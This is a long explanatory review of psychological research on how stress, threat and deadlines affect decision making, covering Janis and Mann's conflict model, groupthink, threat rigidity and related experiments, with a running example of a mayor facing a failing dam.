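Much of the evidence in *Decision Making* consists of cases that Janis and Mann interpreted afterwards. For example, they saw defensive avoidance in the Nixon administration's neglect of warnings about an energy crisis and in Admiral Kimmel's failure at Pearl Harbor. They also cited an experiment in which Mann, Janis and Chaplin made students choose between a nasty taste and a loud noise. The students' hearts beat fastest when they announced their choice, and slowed once they learned they would be spared both. Janis and Mann concluded that having to decide is stressful. Tait pointed out that the prospect of the taste or the noise could explain the result equally well.

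Janis and Mann admitted that no study so far had been designed as a decisive test of their model. Nine years later, Tait found that other authors had cited the book more than 200 times, but only one study had tried to test the model. In that study, Perry, Lindell and Green interviewed 230 people living at three distances from Mount St. Helens, a volcano in Washington State that was threatening to erupt. They expected the people living closest to see the most risk and to respond differently from the rest. But people at all three distances saw about the same risk, so the researchers could not compare how people responded to different levels of perceived risk. They still counted the study as support because everyone seemed to see a high risk and to be looking for information. Tait rejected this conclusion, and it is hard to see what result would have counted against the model.

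Tait's own test was more careful. In the autumn of 1984 she sent questionnaires to about 950 manufacturing companies in Michigan, and 438 replied. Of these, 263 had recently opened or expanded a plant or planned to do so soon. About half of this group's respondents were presidents or chief executives. They rated how stressful, rushed, risky and important the decision had been, and Tait added the four ratings to get a stress score from 4 to 20. She then divided the executives into three roughly equal groups.

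Tait did not try to identify all five patterns. She tested a simpler prediction, that people decide most carefully under moderate stress and less carefully when stress is low or high. Drawn as a graph, this gives an upside-down U. The averages below come from 175 of the executives:

| Measure of vigilance | Low stress | Moderate stress | High stress | Pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of alternatives considered | 3.17 | 3.67 | 2.92 | Weak upside-down U |
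| Number of site features researched | 10.83 | 12.33 | 9.76 | No reliable relationship |
| Estimating risks and costs (rating) | 3.49 | 3.81 | 4.10 | Rises with stress |
| Re-examining alternatives (rating) | 2.60 | 2.69 | 3.34 | Rises with stress |

Only the number of alternatives followed the predicted curve, and the evidence for that was weak. If stress made no difference, chance would produce a result this strong about 8 times in 100. Tait used four measures, and if they were independent, the probability that at least one would look this good by chance would be 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28 percent.

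The two clearest results go against the simple prediction, since the most stressed executives were the most likely to estimate risks and to go back over their options. Tait doubted that going back over options was always good, because a worried executive may keep returning to ones without merit. None of the habits that varied with stress was associated with better decisions on any of her measures. Executives who had researched more features of the sites judged them more accurately, as far as she could check against published statistics, but this kind of research had no reliable connection with stress.

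The four measures of vigilance also correlated only weakly with each other (between 0.08 and 0.24). An executive who looked at many sites was not much more likely than others to estimate the risks carefully. Janis and Mann treated the seven criteria as parts of one careful way of deciding. If the parts respond differently to stress, it makes little sense to ask whether stress makes people more or less vigilant overall.

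Tait had planned a fifth stress question for her questionnaire, about how little confidence the executives had at first that they could find the best solution. Of all her questions, this was the closest to Janis and Mann's idea of hope. The answers had almost no correlation with reported stress (0.01) or time pressure (−0.03), so she left the question out of the score. That was statistically reasonable, and the near-zero correlation with time pressure fits the idea that hope and time are separate. But leaving it out meant she never tested whether executives who had lost hope put off their decisions.

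The survey is weak evidence about crises. The executives were recalling their feelings up to five years later, and only one person answered for each company. Some may have felt stressed because there were few suitable sites, so that the shortage of options caused the stress rather than the reverse. Most importantly, choosing a factory site is very different from deciding whether to evacuate a town. Ramon Aldag, who reviewed the book in 1980, had already objected that its solid evidence came from people facing surgery, floods and fires, who were under far more stress than most managers. His objection limits what the model can explain about business, but it also means a survey of businesses can't refute the model's predictions about a president with five minutes to decide.

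### Measuring people's habits

Much later research uses the Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire, which Mann and three colleagues published in 1997. According to *Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire*, a reference page from the UBC Sauder business school, it was meant to improve on one Mann had written in 1982. People rate how true each of 22 statements is of them. The statements form four scales: vigilance, hypervigilance, procrastination and buck-passing (leaving decisions to others). *Decision-Making Styles, Prosociality, and Behavioral Difficulties in Adolescent Offenders* gives an example from the hypervigilance scale, a statement about feeling very rushed when one has to decide. The questionnaire has no scale for bolstering or the two unconflicted patterns.

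*Psychometric Study of Two Decision-Making Measures* (2024) found that the answers of 1,562 adults aged 18 to 90 did fall into these four groups, which suggests that haste, delay and buck-passing are at least partly different habits. The separation may not hold everywhere, though. *The commission of crime from the perspective of decision-making differences* used a Chinese version with only three scales. One of them, "hesitation", includes a statement about being unable to think straight when deciding in a hurry, which is part of the hypervigilance scale in the original.

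People can also show more of the bad patterns without being less vigilant. In *The relationship between impulsivity and decision-making styles in individuals with episodic migraine*, people with migraine scored higher than a comparison group on all three bad patterns, but the groups did not differ in vigilance. Like Tait's results, this is evidence against ranking people's decision-making on a single scale from careless to careful.

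None of this tests the model's main claim, because the questionnaire is about how people usually decide. *Commonalities and differences in trait-like, risky, and utilitarian decision-making styles*, which compares people who have stopped using heroin with their siblings, treats the scores as measures of personality. The mayor's personality is the same whether she has a day or ten minutes to decide, but Janis and Mann predicted that her behavior would differ. Her answers about how she usually decides can't show whether they were right.

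### The problem of circularity

A defender of the model could say that Tait's most stressed executives were only moderately stressed, and Tait thought that she might have measured only the middle of the range. But if the only evidence for moderate stress is that the executives were still thinking carefully, the argument is circular, because it uses the behavior to infer the stress that is supposed to explain it. No result could then count against the model.

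The five patterns are also hard to recognize from the outside. Tait noted that in Janis and Mann's table, unconflicted adherence differs from defensive avoidance on only one criterion. Hypervigilant people do well on some criteria at some times and badly at others, so they can look like people who are avoiding the problem. She suspected that the full model might be untestable. Experimenters cannot ethically frighten people enough, and people who are justifying themselves may not report honestly how they decided. Researchers are left with case studies, where expecting panic may well lead them to find it.

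In *Understanding the Impact of Emotional Stress on Crisis Decision Making* (2022), Sawatzky, a US Navy intelligence officer, tried to repair the model's account of where stress comes from. Janis and Mann held that deliberating about what to do in a crisis causes leaders stress, and then used that stress to explain how leaders deliberate. Sawatzky wanted a measure of stress that did not depend on the deliberation, and chose the complexity of leaders' thinking. Researchers can score this from a text, giving low marks to passages that recognize only one point of view and higher marks to those that distinguish and connect several. Sawatzky applied the measure to American leaders in two early Cold War crises and then reformulated the model.

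A separate score is an improvement because a researcher can calculate it without first deciding whether the leader chose well. But it still measures thinking, and the model is supposed to explain how stress affects thinking. The mayor might give a blunt, one-sided order because she is terrified, or because she has finished weighing the arguments and wants people to move. The reasoning becomes circular again if a researcher treats her simple language as evidence of stress and then uses that stress to explain her simple reasoning.

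Historians could avoid part of the problem by checking notes written before the decision for leaders' answers to the four questions. The model predicts haste if the mayor wrote "there must be a way, but we have no time", and avoidance if she wrote "we have all night, but nothing will work". Either prediction could turn out to be wrong, and historians could test it without guessing how frightened she was.

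## What do experiments show about stress and short deadlines?

In a real crisis, fear and a shortage of time usually come together, so historians can seldom tell which one caused a bad decision. Experimenters can separate them by frightening people who have no deadline, or by hurrying people who have nothing to fear. In both kinds of experiment, people tend to look at less information before they choose. Those with no deadline could have kept looking, whereas those with only fifteen seconds have to leave something out.

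### Threat without a deadline

In 1987 the Israeli psychologist Giora Keinan tested whether people decide badly under stress because they fail to look at all the options. He gave 101 students, aged 20 to 40, problems to solve on a computer with no time limit. Some worked under stress they could control, some under stress they could not, and some under none.

Students in both stressed groups were more likely than unstressed students to answer before looking at every option, and they went through the options less systematically. How students searched was related to whether they answered correctly. Having control over the stress made no difference.

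Keinan's results do not fit easily with Janis and Mann's model, in which people search frantically and settle too early because they believe time is running out. Keinan's students had no time limit. They may have felt rushed anyway, as people under stress often do. If they did not, fear alone can produce something that looks like hypervigilance, and a longer deadline would help a frightened leader less than the model implies.

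The task made early answers look especially bad because the problems were multiple-choice analogies with a right answer among the options, so checking every option was always worthwhile. A leader, however, has to think up most of the options and may be right to stop at the first good one.

Klein and Baradell (1993), in *Relationship of life stress and body consciousness to hypervigilant decision making*, used Keinan's analogy task to study the effects of stress from 61 students' own lives. The more anxious the students were, the worse they did. Unpleasant life events made little difference to the performance of students who paid little attention to their bodily sensations. The study is weaker evidence about causes, because struggling with the analogies could have made the students anxious.

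*Decision making under stress* (Mata, 2015) summarizes an experiment that Mata ran with Szymon Wichary and Jörg Rieskamp. They showed people very unpleasant pictures just before each decision and measured their arousal by skin conductance, which is more direct than inferring stress from the decisions. These people concentrated on the most important information and used simpler rules than a comparison group, rather than looking for more information to feel less uncertain. Mata leaves open when this does harm.

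People can experience a demanding situation as a challenge or a threat. In *Decisions Under Distress*, researchers gave some people positive feedback, meant to make them feel up to the task, and gave others negative feedback, meant to make them feel threatened. Everyone then answered questions that people usually solve by starting from a number they know and adjusting it. For example, someone asked for the boiling point of water on a high mountain might start from 100 °C and work down. The challenged group adjusted further than the threatened group, and the difference was linked to how their hearts and circulation responded.

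Most of these findings come from single studies of modest size, in a field with a poor record of replication. Mata also describes a project in which researchers repeated 100 psychological studies. Of the originals, 97 percent had statistically significant results, but only 36 percent of the repeats did, and their effects were on average half as large. Experiments with other tasks give some support to Keinan's finding that stress cuts the search short, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

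### Deadlines without threat

Early research on deadlines drew on a 1960 paper by James Miller about how people respond to more information than they can handle. They can work faster, consider only the most important information, or avoid the problem and essentially guess. In 1974 Peter Wright argued that a short deadline, like any other added difficulty, makes people simplify the task. In his study, hurried people gave more weight to negative information and neglected the positive. Ben Zur and Breznitz found the same in 1981 when people chose between gambles. Someone who looks mainly at the possible losses will tend to pick the safer gamble.

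Hurried people don't always focus on negative information. *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016) cites a 1990 study in which hurried participants favored positive information. Maule and Summers explain the conflicting findings by proposing that people focus on the most important information, which may be a danger in one choice and an attraction in another. That is plausible, but it could explain any result unless researchers decide beforehand what counts as important.

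Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, did decide this beforehand. They also worked out how people with too little time ought to choose. Suppose that the mayor with the failing dam has four plans, and scores each from 0 to 100 on three criteria. Protecting patients has a weight of 0.6, speed 0.3 and property 0.1:

| Plan | Patients (0.6) | Speed (0.3) | Property (0.1) | Weighted total |
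| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road | 40 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| School | 50 | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| Hospital's upper floors | 90 | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| Lower the reservoir | 80 | 90 | 50 | 80 |

Lowering the reservoir is best, with a total of 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 80. If the mayor has time to work out every total, she will find it. But with this method she finishes one plan before starting the next, so if she runs out of time after two plans, she has to take the school, with a total of 50. Choosing at random would have given her 60 on average.

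She could instead take the criteria in order of importance and drop every plan that scores below 60 on each one, a rule the psychologist Amos Tversky called elimination by aspects. She drops the road and the school for their scores on patients, then the upper floors for their score on speed. This leaves the reservoir after she has looked at six of the twelve scores. If time runs out after the first criterion, she can still choose between the two remaining plans, which are worth 70 and 80.

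Payne and colleagues compared such rules by their relative accuracy:

relative accuracy = (value of chosen option − average value of random choice) ÷ (value of best option − average value of random choice)

The mayor's relative accuracy is (50 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = −0.5 if she has to stop weighing after two plans, and averages (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.75 if she has to stop eliminating after one criterion. Weighing would have worked well, even unfinished, if she had happened to start with the reservoir.

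Payne and colleagues had a computer apply ten decision rules to 200 random problems in each of 288 conditions, so that luck on individual problems would average out. They counted every step, such as reading a score or comparing two, as one operation. Fully weighing two options with two attributes each took about 28 operations, while eight options with eight attributes each took about 400. The tightest time limit allowed 50 operations.

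With that limit, the relative accuracy of full weighing fell from 1 to about 0.2 in one type of problem. The average relative accuracy of elimination by aspects fell only from 0.69 to 0.56, and it was the most accurate rule in three of the four types of problem. So when time is very short, it is usually better to look roughly at all the options than carefully at a few. This assumes that somebody has already listed and scored the options, which is a large part of the work in a crisis.

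Payne and colleagues then tested whether people behave this way. They gave 16 students at Duke University 40 choices, each among four gambles with four possible outcomes, for a chance to win up to $9.99. Boxes on a screen hid the amounts and probabilities, and each opened only while the student pointed at it with a mouse. Half of the choices had a 15-second limit, shown by a clock on the screen that slowly disappeared. Another ten students did the same with a 25-second limit.

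| Measure | No limit (16 students) | 15 seconds (same students) | No limit (10 students) | 25 seconds (same students) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boxes opened per choice | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of looking time spent on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |

In both experiments the students sped up considerably. They also filtered, if filtering means spending a larger share of their time on the most likely outcome, but that share rose by only two or three percentage points.

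With 15 seconds, the students also compared the gambles one outcome at a time somewhat more often, as elimination by aspects requires. Payne and colleagues saw this as a change of method, although the difference on this measure narrowly missed statistical significance. There was no sign of a change with 25 seconds. The researchers suggested that people first speed up, then filter, and change their method only if that isn't enough. This order is a guess based on comparing two small groups of students, and nobody took part in both experiments.

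The 15-second limit reduced the students' relative accuracy from 0.62 to 0.48, but nearly all of the loss came in the first 20 problems. In the last 20, they chose about as well with the limit as without it. They learned to cope with the deadline in less than an hour, on problems that were all of the same kind.

Researchers can't completely separate deadlines from fear, even in the laboratory. Maule and Summers describe an experiment from 2000 in which a deadline made people feel more anxious and more energetic. Watching the clock also takes some attention, so people with a deadline may do worse for reasons unrelated to how much time they have.

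### From deliberation to habit

A common theory is that stress moves people from deliberate thought to automatic responses, or loosely, intuition. Short deadlines may do the same. Maule and Summers cite a 2004 study by Betsch and colleagues in which hurried people were more likely to fall back on habits they had learned earlier.

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 studies with 2,486 participants to examine how stress affects deliberate control. The effects below are in standard deviations, and a negative number means stressed people did worse.

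| Ability | What it involves | Effect of stress | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and updating it | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Cognitive flexibility | Switching to a new rule or way of thinking | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
| Cognitive inhibition | Ignoring distracting information | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |
| Response inhibition | Holding back an action one is about to take | +0.30 | +0.02 to +0.57 |

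These effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.30 means the average stressed person does as well as someone at the 38th percentile of the unstressed group.

Of these abilities, cognitive flexibility relates most closely to what George meant by cognitive rigidity. In a typical test, people sort cards by a rule that changes partway through. Someone who keeps using the old rule is plainly making a mistake, so the researcher doesn't have to judge whether the evidence justified a change of mind. But giving up a rule about cards is much easier than giving up a belief about an enemy's intentions.

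The evidence on flexibility is also thin, with only six studies and 280 people in total. Shields and colleagues calculated that a single study would need 330 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of this size. In *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching*, stress even reduced how much performance suffered when people switched between two simple eye-movement tasks.

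The results for working memory are firmer and more relevant to leaders. The effect of stress was −0.30 when the task put a heavy load on memory and −0.05, which could easily be chance, when the load was lighter. A president comparing five options while three advisers talk is carrying a heavy load, and may be impaired more by stress than an officer following a checklist.

Stressed people were better than others at response inhibition, which means stopping an action they were about to take. Shields and colleagues thought this was hard to reconcile with the theory that stress causes a general shift from controlled to automatic behavior. An alternative theory is that stress diverts mental effort toward the immediate threat. That would explain the losses in memory and flexibility, but not why stressed people were also easier to distract.

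A test for cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress, probably could not show when a leader's thinking was suffering. Shields and colleagues found that stress did not harm working memory more in studies where it raised cortisol more. When experimenters gave people cortisol, their working memory got worse at first but was better than normal after about an hour. After actual stress, by contrast, working memory got worse as time passed.

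### Gains, losses and plain mistakes

Wright's hurried subjects focused on the negative, but people under stress sometimes do the opposite. *Risk and Reward Are Processed Differently in Decisions Made Under Stress*, a 2012 review by Mara Mather and Nichole Lighthall, reports that stressed people become better at choosing options that have paid off before and worse at avoiding options that have turned out badly. It also reports that men take more risks under stress and women take fewer.

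The two findings may be compatible. Wright's subjects had a deadline and could read the good and bad points of each option, while Mather and Lighthall wrote about stress and choices whose results people had learned from experience. A leader in a crisis may face both situations at once, and these experiments don't show which tendency would be stronger. Fear may also differ from other kinds of stress, since frightened people generally take fewer risks and see risks as greater.

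In 2016, Starcke and Brand pooled studies of stress and decisions under uncertainty. According to *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States*, they found that stress significantly affected decisions only where seeking rewards and taking risks was a bad strategy. They suggested that stress may make people care more about large, immediate rewards, or that stressed people may choose unsystematically, without considering all the options, as Keinan's students did.

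The second explanation may account for some of the disagreement about risk. If stress only makes people careless, they will look like risk takers in a game where the cautious choice is best, because their mistakes will be risky choices, and they will look cautious in a game where the risky choice is best.

Experiments so far also offer little support for George's expectation that people under stress think less about the future. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* pooled 11 studies in which people chose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. Stress made no reliable difference, with an estimated effect of −0.18 and a confidence interval from −0.57 to 0.20. That interval includes moderate effects, and choosing when to receive money is a poor test of how people think about the consequences of an air strike.

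Some researchers have found that pressure helps. Shields and colleagues cite one of their earlier studies, in which stress improved decision making. Maule and Summers cite experiments in which hurried people were less swayed by the wording of a problem and less attracted to a compromise just because it was in the middle. A deadline can also get people to act when they have so many options that they would otherwise put off choosing.

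Johnston, Driskell and Salas challenged Janis and Mann most directly, reporting in 1997 that hypervigilant processing worked better than vigilant processing on a task designed to resemble real work. This is less surprising given Payne's simulation, in which a quick, incomplete search often beat a thorough one. The 1997 result is evidence that skimming information can be sensible, but it doesn't show that panicking is a sensible way to decide.

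### The upside-down U

Many accounts of stress try to explain both its good and bad effects with the upside-down U that Tait tested, in which people do best under moderate stress. The idea goes back to a 1908 experiment in which the American psychologists Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to choose a white box over a black one by giving them electric shocks for mistakes. The mice learned fastest with medium shocks only when the boxes were hard to tell apart. When the difference was obvious, stronger shocks worked better.

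George accepted the curve as a general finding but thought it had limited practical use because its shape differs from person to person. Even for the same person, the point at which stress begins to do harm depends on the task, and it can change from one occasion to the next on the same task. Working in a group also changes the curve, depending on who is in the group and how it is led.

To see why this matters, suppose that a person's performance P depends on stress S, on a scale from 0 to 10, as follows:

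P = 50 + 10S − S²

Performance (P) is best when stress (S) is 5. An experimenter who compares stress levels of 2 and 4 will find that stress helps, because P rises from 66 to 74. One who compares 4 and 6 will find no effect, because P is 74 at both, and one who compares 6 and 8 will find that stress does harm. All three are studying the same person, but none can detect the curve from only two stress levels. An experiment like Keinan's can't test for the curve either, because it only compares stressed people with unstressed ones.

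A proper test for a curve with a peak needs at least three levels of stress and some idea of where the peak should be. Tait's survey had three levels but gave the curve little support. Shields and colleagues graded stressors from 0 to 4. Upsetting videos scored 0, while 90 minutes of induced hypothermia or an hour as a mock prisoner of war scored 4. With each step up the scale, the effect on working memory worsened by about 0.13 standard deviations. That looks more like a steady decline than a curve with a peak, although Shields and colleagues only tested for a straight line.

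If the peak can be anywhere, using the curve to explain past decisions becomes circular, as it could with Tait's executives. To use the curve during a crisis, an adviser would have to know where the president was on it and in which direction the peak lay.

### From students to leaders

George and Holsti warned in 1975 against applying laboratory results directly to leaders. Few of the experiments involved the complicated intellectual work that policymakers do. The subjects were mostly students, who are younger and less experienced than leaders, and they often worked alone, whereas leaders have groups and organizations that can support or constrain them. George added that most people who reach high office have learned to cope with the stress of hard decisions.

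Maule and Summers examined whether the laboratory results on deadlines apply to experienced managers. They surveyed 220 professionals with an average age of 47, most of them managers or directors. Of these, 209 described a recent decision they had made under time pressure, such as whom to hire, how much to bid for a job or whether to move offices. These respondents then rated how much they had used each of 37 ways of dealing with the pressure, which Maule and Summers grouped into six types.

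Filtering was common, with an average rating of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. Intuition scored 3.0 and speeding up 2.7. The managers reported doing much the same things as the students, but they also worked longer (3.2) and got other people to help (2.7), which laboratory experiments usually don't allow. They seldom ignored the deadline or tried to change it (1.8), perhaps because they could not or did not think to try.

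Managers who used one method a lot tended to use the others a lot too, whereas in the 2000 experiment people who filtered more sped up less. A manager who has days instead of seconds can do both. But some people give high ratings to everything on a questionnaire, which would also produce this pattern. The managers were describing their own behavior from memory. Nobody checked whether their decisions were good, and few of those decisions were probably as frightening as a missile warning.

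Based on the survey, leaders probably also speed up and filter information when they are short of time, but it is less clear that their decisions get worse. The Duke students recovered most of their accuracy after 20 similar problems, so experience probably protects the judgment of a fire chief or surgeon who sees similar emergencies every month. A president may face only one nuclear crisis, and habits from ordinary politics may not suit it.

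Keinan's result is harder to apply to leaders, because the managers' survey had no comparable test of whether fear makes people stop looking through their options. Leaders may cope with fear better than students do, but they also face far worse threats than an experimenter can create and have much more to keep in mind. Unlike a student alone at a computer, though, a president has staff who can remember what he forgets and check the options he has skipped, as long as they are not just as frightened.

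## How do advisory groups and organizations react to threat?

Frightened advisers may turn to one another for comfort. George compared small groups of policymakers to combat units, in which close ties help soldiers cope with danger. Some people who attended Lyndon Johnson's meetings on the Vietnam War thought his inner circle had come to act like an embattled group, protecting itself from critics.

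### Groupthink

After the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba by CIA-trained exiles in April 1961, President Kennedy asked, "How could we have been so stupid?" Janis began *Groupthink* with that question. He wrote that stupidity could not be the answer, because the men who approved the plan were among the most talented ever to serve in an American government.

His explanation was that agreement is comforting. People who share responsibility for a grave decision worry that they are making a mistake or acting immorally. They also have no common measure for weighing, say, lives against national prestige. If colleagues they respect all favor the same plan, each can feel that it must be sound, and the group stops testing whether it is. George distinguished this from the familiar pressure that groups put on dissenting members, which can occur without a crisis. In Janis's account, members may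 stop criticizing the plan because they value the group's support, even if no one pressures them.

Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, set out the model in three stages:

| Stage | What Janis expected |
| --- | --- |
| Preconditions | The group is close-knit and cut off from experts. It has no methodical way of searching for options, and its leader pushes a view. Its members are under high stress, with low self-esteem and little hope of finding anything better than the leader's choice. |
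| Symptoms | Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and stereotype outsiders. They press dissenters, censor themselves and believe that everyone agrees. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome views. |
| Defects in the decision | The group surveys its goals and alternatives incompletely and doesn't examine the risks of its favorite or return to options it rejected. It gathers little information, reads it selectively and makes no plan for failure. |

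The historian Arthur Schlesinger, then a White House adviser, showed one of these symptoms before the Bay of Pigs. He had argued against the landing in writing but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for saying so little. Robert Kennedy acted as a mindguard when he took Schlesinger aside and told him to drop the matter because the president had made up his mind.

In Janis and Mann's model, little hope of finding anything better also leads to defensive avoidance. Groupthink looks much like bolstering done by a whole group, and it doesn't need a short deadline. Kennedy had been in office for nearly three months when the exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, so the case is better evidence about anxiety than about time pressure.

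Janis used the Cuban missile crisis as a contrasting example of good decision making. Many of the same people had taken part in the Bay of Pigs decision, and they were surely under more stress during the missile crisis, so closeness and stress can't be sufficient for groupthink. But Janis knew how each case had ended when he looked for symptoms, which could have biased him. In 1979 the psychologist Philip Tetlock coded public statements from five of Janis's cases as a more systematic check. Leaders in the groupthink cases described the issues more simply and praised their own side more, but they did not stereotype their opponents more. Public statements are also an imperfect source, because a politician may simplify for an audience.

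Other cases fit the model only in part. Researchers who coded 88 statements from the official report on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster found signs of high stress and several of the symptoms, but little sign that the people involved were close. Richard Nixon's aides during Watergate often disliked one another. The psychologist Bertram Raven thought a desperate wish to stay in the group held them together.

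### Groupthink in the laboratory

Turner and colleagues reviewed six experiments that tried to produce groupthink by creating several of its preconditions. In one, groups of friends or strangers had to advise a school with money problems and a possible teachers' strike. In another, students had 20 minutes to choose which of five employees to lay off. Groups whose leaders pushed their own view discussed fewer solutions. Whether the members were close made little difference, though the close-knit groups in the layoff study shared more information. None of the six experiments found that groupthink conditions made decisions worse.

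Turner and colleagues suspected that the earlier experiments had been too mild, because a story about a school in crisis does not threaten the participants. They gave 60 groups of three students a case about an assembly line that was falling behind because work piled up at the station of an aging worker named Joe. Coders scored the solutions from 1 to 7. Removing Joe, the solution most groups tend to choose, scored 3, and rotating the workers every hour scored 7.

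To threaten half of the groups, the experimenters set up a video camera and said that they would show tapes of badly functioning groups in training courses. To make half of the groups cohesive, they gave each one a name to wear and five minutes to list what its members had in common. The other half listed how their members differed.

| Average solution score | Low cohesion | High cohesion |
| --- | --- | --- |
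| Low threat | 2.32 | 3.40 |
| High threat | 3.87 | 2.39 |

Threat improved the decisions of the non-cohesive groups by about a point and a half and worsened those of the cohesive groups by about a point. Janis predicted the second result, but non-cohesive groups that faced no threat did just as badly as cohesive groups that did. The symptoms of groupthink also did not cluster where Janis predicted. Members of cohesive groups felt more comfortable raising objections, and threatened groups thought of as many alternatives as the others.

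Students in the threatened cohesive groups reported feeling the most threat (2.47), followed by those in groups that were neither threatened nor cohesive (2.38). The other two kinds of group reported about 2.0. The groups that felt most threatened therefore made the worst decisions, whether or not the experimenters had tried to threaten them. Some of these differences could be chance, and the students filled in the questionnaire afterwards, when a poor discussion might itself have left them tense. Still, the camera does not seem to have reliably frightened the students, which makes the experiment a poor test of how fear affects decisions.

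In *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict*, Rempel and Fisher (1997) also looked at how threatened people felt. Groups whose sense of threat rose sharply became worse at solving problems, whether or not they also became more cohesive. Groups with high and rising cohesion got worse too, even without a large rise in threat. Rempel and Fisher read these results as consistent with Janis's model, although the results suggest that either condition can do harm without the other.

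Turner and colleagues then tested why threatened groups do badly. They suspected that members were protecting the group's image, and that an excuse for failure would free them to concentrate on the problem. In an experiment with 123 students, they played background music to some of the threatened cohesive groups and told them it would probably hurt their performance. These groups made better decisions than threatened groups without music. The music itself had made no difference in a trial run with 40 other groups, so the excuse seems to have helped. This supports Janis's idea that groupthink is a way of coping.

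By 1998 groupthink was in the dictionary and most of the relevant textbooks, but fewer than two dozen studies had tested it. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) concluded that researchers had rarely found the full pattern in case studies or laboratory experiments, and that no study had confirmed the chain from preconditions through symptoms to defects in decision-making. They found it ironic that a theory warning against uncritical agreement had been accepted so uncritically. The best-supported part of the model is its least surprising claim, that people discuss less when a leader or an instruction discourages discussion.

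### Threat rigidity

In 1981 the management researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed a broader idea, the threat-rigidity thesis. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of their paper, when vital interests are threatened, people take in less information through fewer channels, and control passes to fewer, more senior people. Both changes push people toward whatever response they have practiced most.

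Staw and colleagues expected a threatened person to attend to less information and rely on habit, a threatened group to rally behind its leader and ignore unusual proposals, and a threatened organization to move decisions toward the top. For individuals, they drew largely on experiments from the 1940s and 1950s. For groups and organizations, they used research on conformity in groups and on organizations in crisis or decline. They collected no new data, and they warned that "threat" and "control" did not have quite the same meaning across these bodies of research.

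Staw and colleagues predicted that a group unites behind its leader only if it blames the threat on something outside and expects to win. If members blame the group's own failings or expect to lose, dissent should grow and the leader should weaken. They also noted that all of Janis's cases involved an outside threat, so the threat, rather than the group's closeness, may have started the trouble.

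Falling back on a practiced response is often sensible. Suppose the mayor's town floods most springs, and her staff have practiced taking people up to the school on the hill. If the river rises a little higher than usual, she should use the drill, because everyone knows what to do and a new plan would waste time. But if the dam is about to fail, the water may reach the school, and the same drill could kill people. Staw and colleagues similarly concluded that rigidity can help when conditions change gradually but does harm when they change so radically that old lessons no longer apply.

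The mayor therefore needs to know which kind of flood is coming. If the thesis is right, she and her staff will take in less information just when they need to find out whether their drill still suits the flood they face.

Tests have supported parts of the rigidity thesis. In 1985 Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly studied 24 groups playing Tycoon, a management simulation. Threatened groups used less information, as predicted, but they did not centralize control. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* studied whole organizations and separated the aspects of threat in the rigidity thesis from those in prospect theory, which explains why people take risks to avoid losses. Threats had the effects that earlier research predicted, but opportunities did not.

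Threat may instead make individuals less rigid. In a thesis, Laycock ran experiments in which the threat was tied to the decisions themselves. Threatened participants did worse than others, were less likely to stick with a choice, and reacted more to short-term rewards. In a second set of experiments, they also learned faster from feedback. People can decide badly by changing course at every new result, which is closer to the switching back and forth that Janis called hypervigilance than to rigidity.

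The thesis that threat makes people rigid has been cited for four decades but remains unsettled. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *Old Habits Die Hard*, published in the *Journal of Management*. They found that the thesis was popular but that many who used it had strayed from its assumptions and core arguments. They asked for clearer accounts of which threats make people rigid and under what conditions, and for studies that follow the effects over time and across individuals, groups and organizations. Without that work, a government can't use the thesis to predict whether a given threat will make its officials rigid.

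### Who decides under threat?

Centralization is easier to observe than narrowed thinking. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tested for it with 78 men at a US Navy technical school. Each man believed he was working over closed-circuit television with a partner named Webster. The researchers told some men that Webster was a lieutenant, who outranked them, and others that he was a seaman, whom they outranked. For each slide, the men judged which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white, saw Webster's answer and then gave a final one. Webster was actually a recording, and his answer differed from the man's initial one on most of the 25 slides.

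Half of the men expected tear gas to enter the room during the task, although none ever did. The researchers also told this half that only their own final score would count for the team. The table shows how often the men kept their own answer when Webster disagreed:

| Webster's rank | No stress | Stress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lieutenant | 57% | 41% |
| Seaman | 73% | 60% |

Under stress, the men who outranked Webster gave way to him more often, and the increase was almost as large as among the men he outranked. If stress concentrated authority, the higher-ranking men should have given way less often. Driskell and Salas concluded that stress makes both leaders and subordinates more open to information from others. They suggested that stressed people may want to check their judgment against someone else's, or to share the blame.

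"Open to information" may be too generous, because Webster gave only an answer and no reasons. The patterns had no visible right answer, so the study can't show whether deferring improved the men's judgment. They may simply have become less sure of themselves. Greater deference by subordinates can also be dangerous. In an earlier flight-simulator study, captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach, and a quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over.

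Driskell and Salas also noted that a leader with one partner has nowhere else to turn for information. The head of a large organization can ignore most of its members and rely on a few trusted people. Many studies of international crises have found that a president or prime minister and a handful of advisers make the main decisions.

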